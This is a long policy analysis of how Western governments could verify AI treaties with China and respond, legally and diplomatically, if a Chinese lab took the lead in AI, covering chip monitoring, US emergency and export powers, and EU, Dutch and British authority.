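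No written agreement limits what American or Chinese labs may build. In September Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes", and China's foreign ministry dismissed American executives' calls to slow down as "fear-mongering". The two governments have instead agreed to talk and to warn each other, and have made one promise about nuclear weapons.

### Whether state control would make a treaty easier

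A treaty on AI would bind governments, which would then have to make their labs comply. That is easier for a government with firm authority over its labs. If Xi promised that no Chinese lab would publish a model above a certain level of hacking ability, officials could enforce the promise through export licences, the CAC's permits and instructions to managers. No lab could delay the order in court for a year. The Manus case showed how quickly a company can comply, even when its new owner is American.

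But Beijing has more authority over its labs than knowledge of what they do, as the alleged data leaks at DeepSeek and Moonshot suggested. Local officials might also protect a lab that brought their province money and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions to shield their factories, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Beijing would probably need to send inspectors to enforce an AI treaty too.

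The more serious objection is that a government that can make its labs obey can also make them keep a secret. Chinese intelligence law already requires companies to conceal the help they give. A state security bureau could move thirty engineers and several thousand chips to a closed site while the lab's public business continued as usual. American officials could try something similar, but with a greater risk of exposure.

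State control helps with a treaty that Beijing wants to keep, because officials could stop a reckless company from breaking it, but makes matters worse if Beijing wants to cheat. Cheating hardly matters in an agreement to share incident warnings, since a government that conceals an accident leaves the other no worse off than it was without the agreement. It matters a great deal in an agreement to slow AI development, so foreign governments would need ways to check compliance without relying on Chinese officials' word.

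### What outsiders could check

Most verification plans focus on chips, because a lab needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides verification into three tasks: monitoring chips in declared data centres, making sure new chips go only to those centres, and finding undeclared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared data centres manageable to monitor. Inspectors could live on site, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure electricity use and network traffic. They could also rerun part of a training job to check whether it produced the results the lab reported. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only whether this would work technically, not whether a government would let foreigners do it.

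New chips are also fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. This concentration helps less with Huawei's chips, which come from factories in China that inspectors would have to enter, though Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's.

Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Epoch AI traced 15.7m of the world's 20.2m frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12m to China in general, and 3.36m to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Just 1% of that last group would fill three data centres of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had located data centres housing only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

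According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. How much could a government do with a site just below that limit? An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at most, and a lab might get 40% of that in a large training run. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need the following times:

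| Training run | Compute | Time at the hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known Chinese run, October 2026 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About two months |
| Threshold in MOFCOM's draft export rules | 10^26 FLOP | Nine to ten months |
| Largest known American run, Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About four years |

It would therefore be easy to break a treaty from one small site if the treaty capped training at the present Chinese level, but difficult if the cap were at the present American level. Even then, several hidden sites could share the work, and a lab with better methods would need less compute for the same result. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so after three years a site using the same power could hold about four times as much compute.

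Governments could look for hidden sites in other ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. That rating looks optimistic for China, where an engineer who talked to foreign inspectors might face espionage charges unless the treaty protected them. Analysts could also study the power grid, though a government might avoid detection by powering a site with its own generators. Naval reactors already produce enough electricity for a large data centre.

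Nuclear inspectors examine buildings during construction to check for secret rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting data centres in the same way and using the sales records of companies that supply their specialised parts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concluded that a government could in principle hide chips on the seabed, but that large training runs need too much hands-on repair for this to be an attractive way to cheat. The ships that lay the power cables would also reveal the site.

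Much of this has not yet been put into practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but that the most demanding audits, designed to catch a lab that is actively deceiving inspectors, are not yet feasible. Enforcing export controls could provide some practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that sellers ask customers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a customer who had smuggled them elsewhere could not do.

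Counting chips would do little to control a model that already exists. A lab can copy the model's weights onto a few storage drives, so no inspector could confirm that the lab had deleted every copy. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and a hacking unit could run one in an ordinary office building. If a Chinese lab had already trained the world's best model, an agreement might slow work on its successor, but Western governments could not verify a promise not to use the existing model for espionage.

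Research is also difficult to monitor, because a better training method can begin as an idea in one person's notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including searching for covert projects and monitoring high-risk organisations. It ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits rather than by trials.

Verification only has to expose cheating while the other country can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this and finds that a pause lasts only while each country would have time to respond to a secret advance, and that this time shrinks. If American labs needed three months to copy a Chinese method and train a model with it, inspectors could take a month to find a hidden project, but not a year. Automated research would make the inspectors' task much harder by compressing a year's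 progress into weeks.

### Why a leader might accept limits

Trump has argued that the leading country should refuse. In September he said America was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also claimed that China wanted to stop American progress, but its foreign ministry's dismissal of calls to slow down suggests otherwise. Chinese officials may have feared that a pause would keep China in second place. If China were ahead, each government would probably make the other's argument.

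*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a leading country another reason to be wary of acting alone. In one version of its model, the leader's precautions make an accident at home less likely, but the country behind keeps racing and the danger to the world rises. Beijing would therefore want any limits to bind American labs as well.

Beijing would still have reasons to consider them. A model that can break into government systems threatens the Party no matter who built it. China's lead might also be short, since American labs have far more chips, and a deal could secure some of the benefits of that lead before those labs caught up. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that fairness between the two countries means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). That principle is easy for China to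 support while it is behind, and it is hard to know whether China would still support it after taking the lead.

Western governments could offer several things in return:

- *Limits on their own labs.* If American companies agreed to stop at the same level, Beijing would have less fear of losing its lead during a pause.
- *Chips or rented computing power.* China is short of both, but they would also help the leading lab to extend its lead.
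- *Relief from blacklists and investment limits.* Wang asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies, and removing Zhipu from the Entity List would answer part of that request.
- *A promise not to attack.* Beijing might value this if it believed Western governments were considering sabotage, although cyber operations are difficult to verify.

Rented computing power looks like the most sensible concession to offer Beijing. Chinese labs could use it in monitored data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, and the United States could cut off access if China broke the agreement, which it could not do with Nvidia H200 chips already delivered to China.

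So far Washington has kept these subjects apart. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the agenda of September's AI talks, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department restricted the rentals that Washington might have offered in a trade. Trump did suggest that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He did not ask for safety measures in exchange.

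The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, argues that America's attempt to contain China rules out any worldwide agreement on AI safety. Events since then only partly support this. The two governments set up their dialogue while the controls were in force, and the new chip rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting. But the governments have agreed only on measures that required neither to give anything up. A slowdown would be much harder to arrange while one side was trying to deprive the other of chips.

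Waiting until China is ahead would weaken the West's negotiating position. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators were already saying in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared falling behind. Nobody can be sure yet who will lead in 2028, so each government has some reason to accept limits that would bind whichever country does. Beijing would have much less reason to accept them if China were clearly ahead.

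### Dealing with the labs themselves

Western organisations can talk to Chinese companies without a treaty. They can test models with them, press them for public commitments, keep up contacts between researchers and hire Chinese staff.

So far Western governments have mostly tested Chinese models without the companies' help, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. No leading Chinese lab is known to have given a Western testing body an unreleased model. If one did, both sides could find dangerous abilities before criminals could use them. But the lab would need to be sure the testers would not steal its methods, and the testers would have to avoid showing a rival which attacks worked best. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would be a modest start, since officials can compare methods without handing over any models.

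The Chinese authorities could stop joint testing very easily, by invoking the counter-espionage law or the proposed export rules.

Chinese labs have made some public safety commitments. Zhipu signed commitments that companies from several countries adopted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish how they would handle severe risks, and not to develop a model if they could not keep those risks within limits they had set. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance.

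Zhipu's conduct with GLM-5.3 is a better guide to how it will behave than the commitments it signed. The company accepted a small commercial cost by delaying the release of the weights, but the model's safeguards were still easy to defeat. Public promises give outsiders something to hold a company to, but they don't bind officials, who could tell Zhipu to release a model early or hand it over before the safety work was done.

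Contacts between researchers have probably spread more safety knowledge than government talks have. China Chatbot describes a tour of the labs with American and British experts in May 2026, during which technicians were keen to swap technical ideas. One developer's main worry was preventing the company's agents from hacking websites. The team had built its own safety framework, partly from the work of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and had been working on it for months before the CAC issued its advice on agents. American safety research can evidently reach a Chinese lab without negotiation, because METR publishes its work and the lab has a use for it.

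The visitors met only a few people at each company, and the hosts had their own aims. *The Beijing News* quoted an anonymous source who called the exchange a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. The more formal meetings left little room for questions about the state. Chinese safety organisations have also tried to build official links. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, they presented a national network that does the work of a safety institute, according to *The Cairo Review*. Officials can cut off such contacts by refusing visits or permission to travel, but would find it much harder to stop a developer in Beijing from reading METR's reports.

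If a Chinese lab took the lead, recruiting its engineers would be the most valuable of these dealings. An engineer who had helped to train the best model would know which methods worked and which had wasted months, and could save a Western lab much of the time and money needed to find out. Many researchers at American labs grew up in China, but they generally came to the West as students, before they could have learned a Chinese lab's secrets. Researchers also move from American labs to Chinese ones. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI.

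Western governments could make such moves easier by offering quick visas, permanent residence and help for families. They would have to accept some risk of espionage, and their own security rules could be an obstacle. For example, the US government's brief ban on foreigners using Fable 5 would have covered any newly hired Chinese engineers.

Beijing could block the recruitment of Chinese engineers more firmly than any of the other routes. Because its travel curbs reportedly extend to families, an engineer who got out might have to leave a spouse and children behind. A recruitment drive aimed at the leading lab would also give officials a reason to tighten the rules and to distrust the researchers who talk to foreigners about safety. Western labs would do better to recruit students and junior engineers, who know much less but whom Beijing does not yet consider important enough to stop.

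## Who would decide in Washington, Europe and allied capitals

No Western leader has the legal power to order all of the responses discussed so far. An American president can freeze a company's dollar assets within hours but cannot ratify a treaty alone. The Dutch government licenses the export of chipmaking machines that no other country makes. The European Commission can fine a Chinese AI company for breaking the EU's AI rules, but it can't order espionage or military action.

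### The powers in Washington

The United States has the widest range of powers, divided among several departments.

| Response | Who can order it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop chips, software or technology reaching a lab | BIS, in the Commerce Department | Covers only items under American export law |
| Freeze a lab's assets and ban dealings with it | Treasury, using the President's emergency powers | Exempts "informational materials" |
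| Ban American investment in a lab | Treasury | Covers only American investors and firms they control |
| Keep foreign technology out of private American networks | Commerce, using the same emergency powers | Has the same exemption |
| Remove a model from government systems | Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the intelligence director | Each covers only its own part of government |
| Sabotage a lab covertly | The President, in a signed order | Congress's intelligence committees must be told |
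| Use military force | The President, as commander-in-chief | Congress declares war and controls the money |
| Make a binding treaty | The President | Two-thirds of the Senate must consent |

The emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. He can then block almost any transaction involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, provided the property or the person handling it is under American jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets him confiscate foreign property only if the United States is at war or has been attacked. He could freeze a Chinese lab's American bank account on the day the lab took the lead, but he couldn't seize the money.

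The President might not need to declare a new emergency. President Obama declared one over foreign hacking in April 2015, and President Trump renewed it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). That emergency would fit a lab that had helped hackers, but it would be harder to apply to one that had only built a very good model, and the President would probably want a new declaration in that case.

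IEEPA is much weaker against software that people can download, because it does not let the President restrict, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994. John Costello, a former Commerce official, called the exception "a proxy for the First Amendment" in Reuters' *Why a broad US TikTok ban is unlikely to take effect soon*.

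Trump ran into the exception when he tried to ban TikTok in 2020. The Commerce Department published its list of prohibited transactions on September 18th, and a judge blocked the first nine days later. In December, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the rest. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok to be sold or shut down, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump then chose not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer.

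The law is unsettled on whether a model's weights are "informational materials". They are a file of numbers that a developer publishes for anyone to read, which favours the exception. But people use them as a tool, and a court might see them as more like a machine than a book. A ban on paying for DeepSeek's online service would be easier to defend than a ban on downloading its weights, because the customer is buying a continuing service from a Chinese company.

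In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in another way, holding in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the President's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that lower courts had let the tariffs stay in effect until the justices ruled. An emergency measure against a Chinese lab might likewise operate for months before the courts struck it down.

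### Exports, investment and government systems

BIS gets its authority from a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its quickest option is to notify a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS used such a letter in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal basis as novel and uncertain, because users receive the model's answers but never the model itself.

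The law does much less to keep Chinese models out of America. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for eighteen months when Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model, which was already public, to investigate the July break-in. This suggests that listing a lab does not cut off American access to its models, although a source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) said that adding Chinese labs to the list would effectively do so.

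Treasury can impose full sanctions and runs the limits on outbound investment. These limits began as an executive order, but Congress put them into law in December 2025. Treasury must issue revised rules by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the outbound investment security program* (2026). The new law also lets the President ban Americans from buying the shares or debt of certain Chinese companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act introduces new outbound investment regime* (2025). If he applied the ban to Zhipu or MiniMax, Americans could no longer buy their shares in Hong Kong.

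The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is a softer measure, and its timing in 2026 was plainly political. The Pentagon announced an update on February 13th and withdrew it the same morning, weeks before Trump was due to visit Beijing, according to *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026). It published an almost identical list on June 10th, after the trip. The only notable difference that DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, found was that two Chinese memory-chip makers stayed on the June list.

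Commerce has another office that can ban foreign technology from private networks when a hostile government might exploit it. In 2024 it stopped the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in America. Axios reports that Commerce circulated draft rules in 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models, but officials who feared stifling innovation blocked them. Those officials also blocked a planned executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

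Restricting AI products on government systems is legally simpler, because a government can decline to use a product without banning others from using it. Three US officials can exclude a supplier: the homeland security secretary for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the armed forces, and the director of national intelligence for the spy agencies (Mayer Brown (2026)). All three have now excluded DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the intelligence director gave no reasons, and that only the civilian order covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models.

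### Covert action, force and the checks on both

To sabotage a Chinese lab covertly, the President must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. He must report it to the congressional intelligence committees, normally before it starts, but in extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. Neither the committees nor the leaders can veto the operation, though they can object in private and Congress can later refuse to fund it. The armed forces carry out many cyber operations under a different procedure, in which the Pentagon notifies the armed services committees of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours.

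The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a President who orders an open attack to report it to Congress within 48 hours and end the fighting within 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress approves. Presidents have disputed parts of the law and have often ordered short strikes without a vote, as Trump did against Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. An attack on a data centre could be over in an hour, so Congress's power to declare war would matter mainly if China retaliated and the fighting continued.

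Congress has a similar problem with economic emergencies. The laws it passed in the 1970s let both houses vote to end an emergency without the President's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the President can veto, so it usually needs two-thirds of both houses. IEEPA also requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" and to report every six months, but he does not need its approval to act. Casey and Rennack (2024) note in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that some people doubt this oversight is strong enough for such sweeping powers.

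Courts can act faster than Congress, but they have less room to intervene on exports than on imports. The 2018 export law exempts BIS regulations from much of the usual procedure for making and challenging them. A company challenging a rule would generally have to show that BIS had exceeded the statute or breached the Constitution. The strongest legal objection to the November rule is that BIS may not have the authority to regulate rented computing power, and that objection would largely disappear if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

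### The fight over chip policy in November 2026

Even when the law is clear about who can sign an order, that official may refuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued through much of 2026 about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said on television that four other parts of the government had wanted the company on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

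Formally, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defence, Energy and, in some cases, Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List, and it can add a name by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the decisions, so it has many chances to delay.

Trump approved action against chip diversion at least three times, in May, August and on November 5th, according to an Axios investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. At a meeting in November, Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war. Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and then told officials to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick proposed drawing up options and coming back. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick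 but did not immediately respond to the other claims.

The account relies on unnamed officials, some of whom probably wanted Lutnick to look bad. But there is public evidence of the split. When BIS issued its rule on rented computing power on November 15th, it said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, took this to mean that others had pushed a reluctant Commerce to finish the rule, according to Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división*. Within hours, Trump, who was about to fly to Asia to meet Xi, told reporters that he understood both sides and would make a decision.

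Commerce and Treasury don't take fixed sides on whether to sell to China or restrict sales. In October 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick helped persuade Trump not to discuss sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China*. The underlying dispute, described in Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, is whether trade deals and friendly relations with Beijing are worth the security risks. It would probably flare up again if a Chinese lab took the lead, because Beijing would have more to offer and more to threaten with.

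### What Brussels controls and what it doesn't

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state but make trade policy the EU's responsibility. A response to a Chinese AI lab involves both. The governments in Paris, Berlin and the other capitals decide on spying on the lab, defending their ministries from it and taking part in sabotage. The EU handles tariffs and trade agreements.

The Commission's most direct power over a Chinese developer comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The law applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the largest Chinese models exceed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model for serious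 dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. That would worry Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, but a start-up with no European office might ignore the fine. If a developer clearly excludes Europe from a release, the duties may pass to a European company that builds the model into a product, because the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider.

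The EU AI Act does not cover a model that a lab keeps in China for its own use or for the party-state. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's authority is therefore mostly limited to Chinese models that Europeans can buy or download.

EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so any one of them can block a proposal. The EU has a procedure for sanctioning hackers, which it used against a Chinese company in 2020, but the governments would need evidence of a cyberattack. A national data protection authority can act much sooner, as Italy's did when it blocked DeepSeek's app.

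The EU has a common list of sensitive goods, but national officials decide whether to license a particular export. A member state can also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

The Netherlands has used these powers on ASML, whose most advanced machines no other company can make. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let an export licence for those machines lapse in 2019, and none of the machines has reached China. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for some of ASML's older but still powerful machines. A month later the United States claimed control over two more models because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of those two models from the United States.

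Officially, the Dutch government made these decisions for its own security, but Washington had set the direction and could threaten to apply US law if the Dutch refused. By cooperating, the Dutch gained the power to decide individual applications, including those for the spare parts and repairs that keep machines in China running. None of this required EU approval.

### One government acting alone

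The Netherlands went further with Nexperia, a maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the economics minister used a 1952 law meant for securing scarce goods to bar Nexperia from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. The Dutch government feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court then suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under independent management, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

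China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers well beyond the Netherlands ran short of parts. In November 2025, after talks, the minister suspended his order and Beijing eased its restrictions. But the court's measures, which the minister could not lift, stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court extended them for the duration of its investigation.

The Dutch regained control of Nexperia in Europe but lost control of its Chinese subsidiaries, which stopped taking instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen in October 2025. Wingtech sued in China for 8bn yuan (about $1.2bn), and in August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese businesses until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Wingtech has also suffered, with sales in the first half of 2026 more than 90% lower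 than a year earlier.

Dutch and Chinese courts are now giving contradictory orders. Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch court ordered further protection against interference by Wingtech. Wingtech must withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300m. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no force in China, and warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court's orders could be liable there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The officials the Dutch court appointed are looking for investors. They deny planning to split Nexperia, but Wingtech says they proposed it, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

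Nexperia had its headquarters, managers and much of its technology in Europe, which gave the Dutch government a lot it could control. A Chinese AI lab would have at most a sales office there. Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus more easily because Meta complied and the founders were in China. A Western government acting alone against a lab in Hangzhou would be in the same position as Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, with a claim that the other country's courts would not enforce.

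### Britain

British ministers have a stronger investment law than the Commission does. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can examine, block or reverse a purchase that threatens national security, and companies must notify them of many deals in AI. Nexperia bought a chip factory in Newport, Wales, in 2021, and the following year ministers ordered it to sell at least 86% of its stake. The Act also covers intellectual property, and in 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company.

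Ministers could use the Act to stop a leading Chinese lab from buying a British start-up, but it would give them no power over a model trained in China. They can exclude a supplier from public contracts on security grounds under the Procurement Act 2023. Telecoms companies must follow separate ministerial directions, which is how Britain is removing Huawei from its 5G networks. The foreign secretary can impose sanctions without the agreement of all 27 member governments that the EU needs, and the business department licenses exports.

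AISI, the British testing body, has none of these powers. It can tell ministers how well a Chinese model attacks a network, but it cannot ban the model's use or force a company to hand the model over. It can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. American companies have agreed, as they benefit from its testers' skill and want good relations with the government. AISI would probably learn about a closed Chinese model through whatever online access its developer sold.

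### The chip suppliers, NATO and the G7

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each control something an AI lab needs. Japanese companies make chip-making machines and the specialised chemicals used with them, and Japan's trade ministry added 23 kinds of equipment to its export controls in 2023. Two of the world's three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Taiwan has TSMC, and in 2025 its government added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted customers.

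Washington can partly overrule these governments, since its export rules cover many foreign goods made with American technology. But it needs their customs officers and police to catch violations. It also has to consider what China could do to them, since China is a major market for all three and Taiwan faces the threat of invasion. Seoul might agree to stop a shipment of memory chips only if Washington promised to compensate Samsung and SK Hynix for the lost sales.

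NATO could share intelligence about a Chinese model, coordinate the defence of military networks and declare that a cyberattack had triggered its promise of mutual defence. Its members decide by consensus, and each then chooses what help to give. NATO cannot license chip exports or ban an app. The G7 is less formal, with no founding treaty or permanent staff. It helped coordinate sanctions on Russia in 2022, but each member had to impose them under its own law. South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments control most of the production of memory and advanced chips, belong to neither group and would take part only if invited.

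### If a Chinese lab announced the best model

Suppose that in 2027 a lab in Hangzhou demonstrates a model well ahead of all others. The lab keeps the weights in China and sells limited access online.

*The first day.* No Western official can order the lab to do anything. The President can direct the intelligence agencies to find out how the model was trained and who else has it. BIS can send letters telling chip suppliers and cloud companies to stop serving the lab, and it can do so without warning, as it gave Anthropic none in June. If there is evidence that the lab has helped hackers, Treasury can freeze its dollar assets under the existing emergency. The Dutch trade minister can start reviewing licences for machine parts. AISI can begin testing the model through a paid account, if the lab sells it one. Banks and power companies can block the service themselves and start looking for weaknesses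 in their own systems.

Most of these measures affect the lab's future supplies. The most useful decision that day may be whether Washington gives Western defenders immediate access to the best unreleased model at Anthropic or OpenAI. Washington would also have to decide whether to include Germans and Koreans. Its June order had barred all foreigners, including those in allied countries.

In the first month, the committee that runs the Entity List could vote to add the lab if Commerce proposed it. Congress would hold hearings. If the lab sold access in Europe, its two-week deadline to notify the Commission would pass, and the Commission could demand documents or an evaluation. EU governments would discuss sanctions, which one reluctant member could delay. NATO members could request formal consultations.

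If the President tried to ban Americans from using the model, a customer or civil liberties group would sue. The TikTok case suggests that a judge might rule within days. The government would have a stronger argument than it did then, because this lab would be selling a service and publishing nothing. But the government would still have to explain why an American company should lose access to the best model in the world while its foreign competitors kept it.

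Within the first year, allied controls on memory and chip-making equipment could begin to affect the lab's next model, if the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments had agreed to them early enough. Congress might have passed a law on rented computing or funded an American project, and courts would have heard the main legal challenges. The President could have negotiated limits with Beijing by an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's consent but could be abandoned by his successor. If American intelligence concluded that the lab was automating its research, the US government would also consider sabotage, and very few people in Congress would hear about it.

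Allies could undermine one another's measures at every stage. The Dutch could keep approving spare parts for Chinese factories, and South Korea could refuse to police memory chip shipments. A single EU member could block joint sanctions, and the United States could keep its best model from European banks. Washington could also trade away restrictions it had just asked its allies to adopt, as Trump appeared ready to consider on his way to Shenzhen. After that, a Dutch or Korean minister who had risked Chinese retaliation would be slow to do so again.

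### Who ought to decide

The argument for letting presidents and ministers decide is that they can act in hours, see secret intelligence and negotiate with Beijing. Speed matters because a lead in AI might last only months. But the 2026 record is mixed even on speed. The June order against Anthropic was fast but legally shaky. Action on chip diversion took six months after Trump reportedly first approved it, because his officials disagreed. A president can also both restrict a technology and trade the restriction for soybean sales, which gives him a reason to treat security as something to bargain with.

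Legislatures can give lasting consent. A law passed by Congress is harder to undo in a trade negotiation, and its opponents will have had a hearing. Marsh proposes a two-year joint congressional committee on AGI, with expert staff, access to secrets and the power to summon the labs' leaders. He argues that Congress represents a wider range of values than any administration and changes less abruptly. He also admits that few members know much about the subject and that Congress moves very slowly. The Remote Access Security Act, for example, was still not law ten months after the House passed it.

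Congress cannot consent on behalf of the Dutch or the Koreans. An American rule on memory chips binds South Korean companies whose employees cannot vote in American elections. This is a reason for the United States to agree on the main measures with its allies while the effects on each country are still hypothetical.

A third group would give technical bodies more say. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every capable model, American or Chinese, for dangers in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Models that passed could go on sale, and officials could withdraw one if later tests exposed a flaw. It calls a neutral international agency preferable to an American one. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

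Common tests would make it harder to disguise protectionism as safety. They would work well for a model on open sale, but not for one that a lab kept off the market. Testers can say what a model does, but elected politicians have to decide how much risk of war is worth running to slow a rival down, and answer for the response.

AI companies already have considerable influence. The Cairo Review found that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision on Fable 5 among themselves. It suggests that cloud companies may become a kind of regulator. Amazon hosts the models and can see misuse that officials cannot. It also sells computing power to several competing labs and has invested in Anthropic, so it is hardly a neutral adviser.

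The labs have similar conflicts of interest. In July, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source told Axios that every three to five months, the labs or their allies had brought officials a new idea for banning open models. Many of the 179 companies that signed a letter against restricting Chinese models also have a financial interest, because they save money by using those models.

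It makes sense to require the companies to report what they know, such as a theft of weights or a sudden jump in a rival's abilities, and to let them argue their case in public. But they should not choose which competitors to ban. In an emergency, the most defensible arrangement would let a president or minister act at once, on evidence that a testing body had checked where it could. The order would lapse after a month or two unless the legislature approved it. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed this kind of time limit for national emergencies in general. A president could still act almost as quickly, but would have to persuade Congress before the restriction became a bargaining chip.
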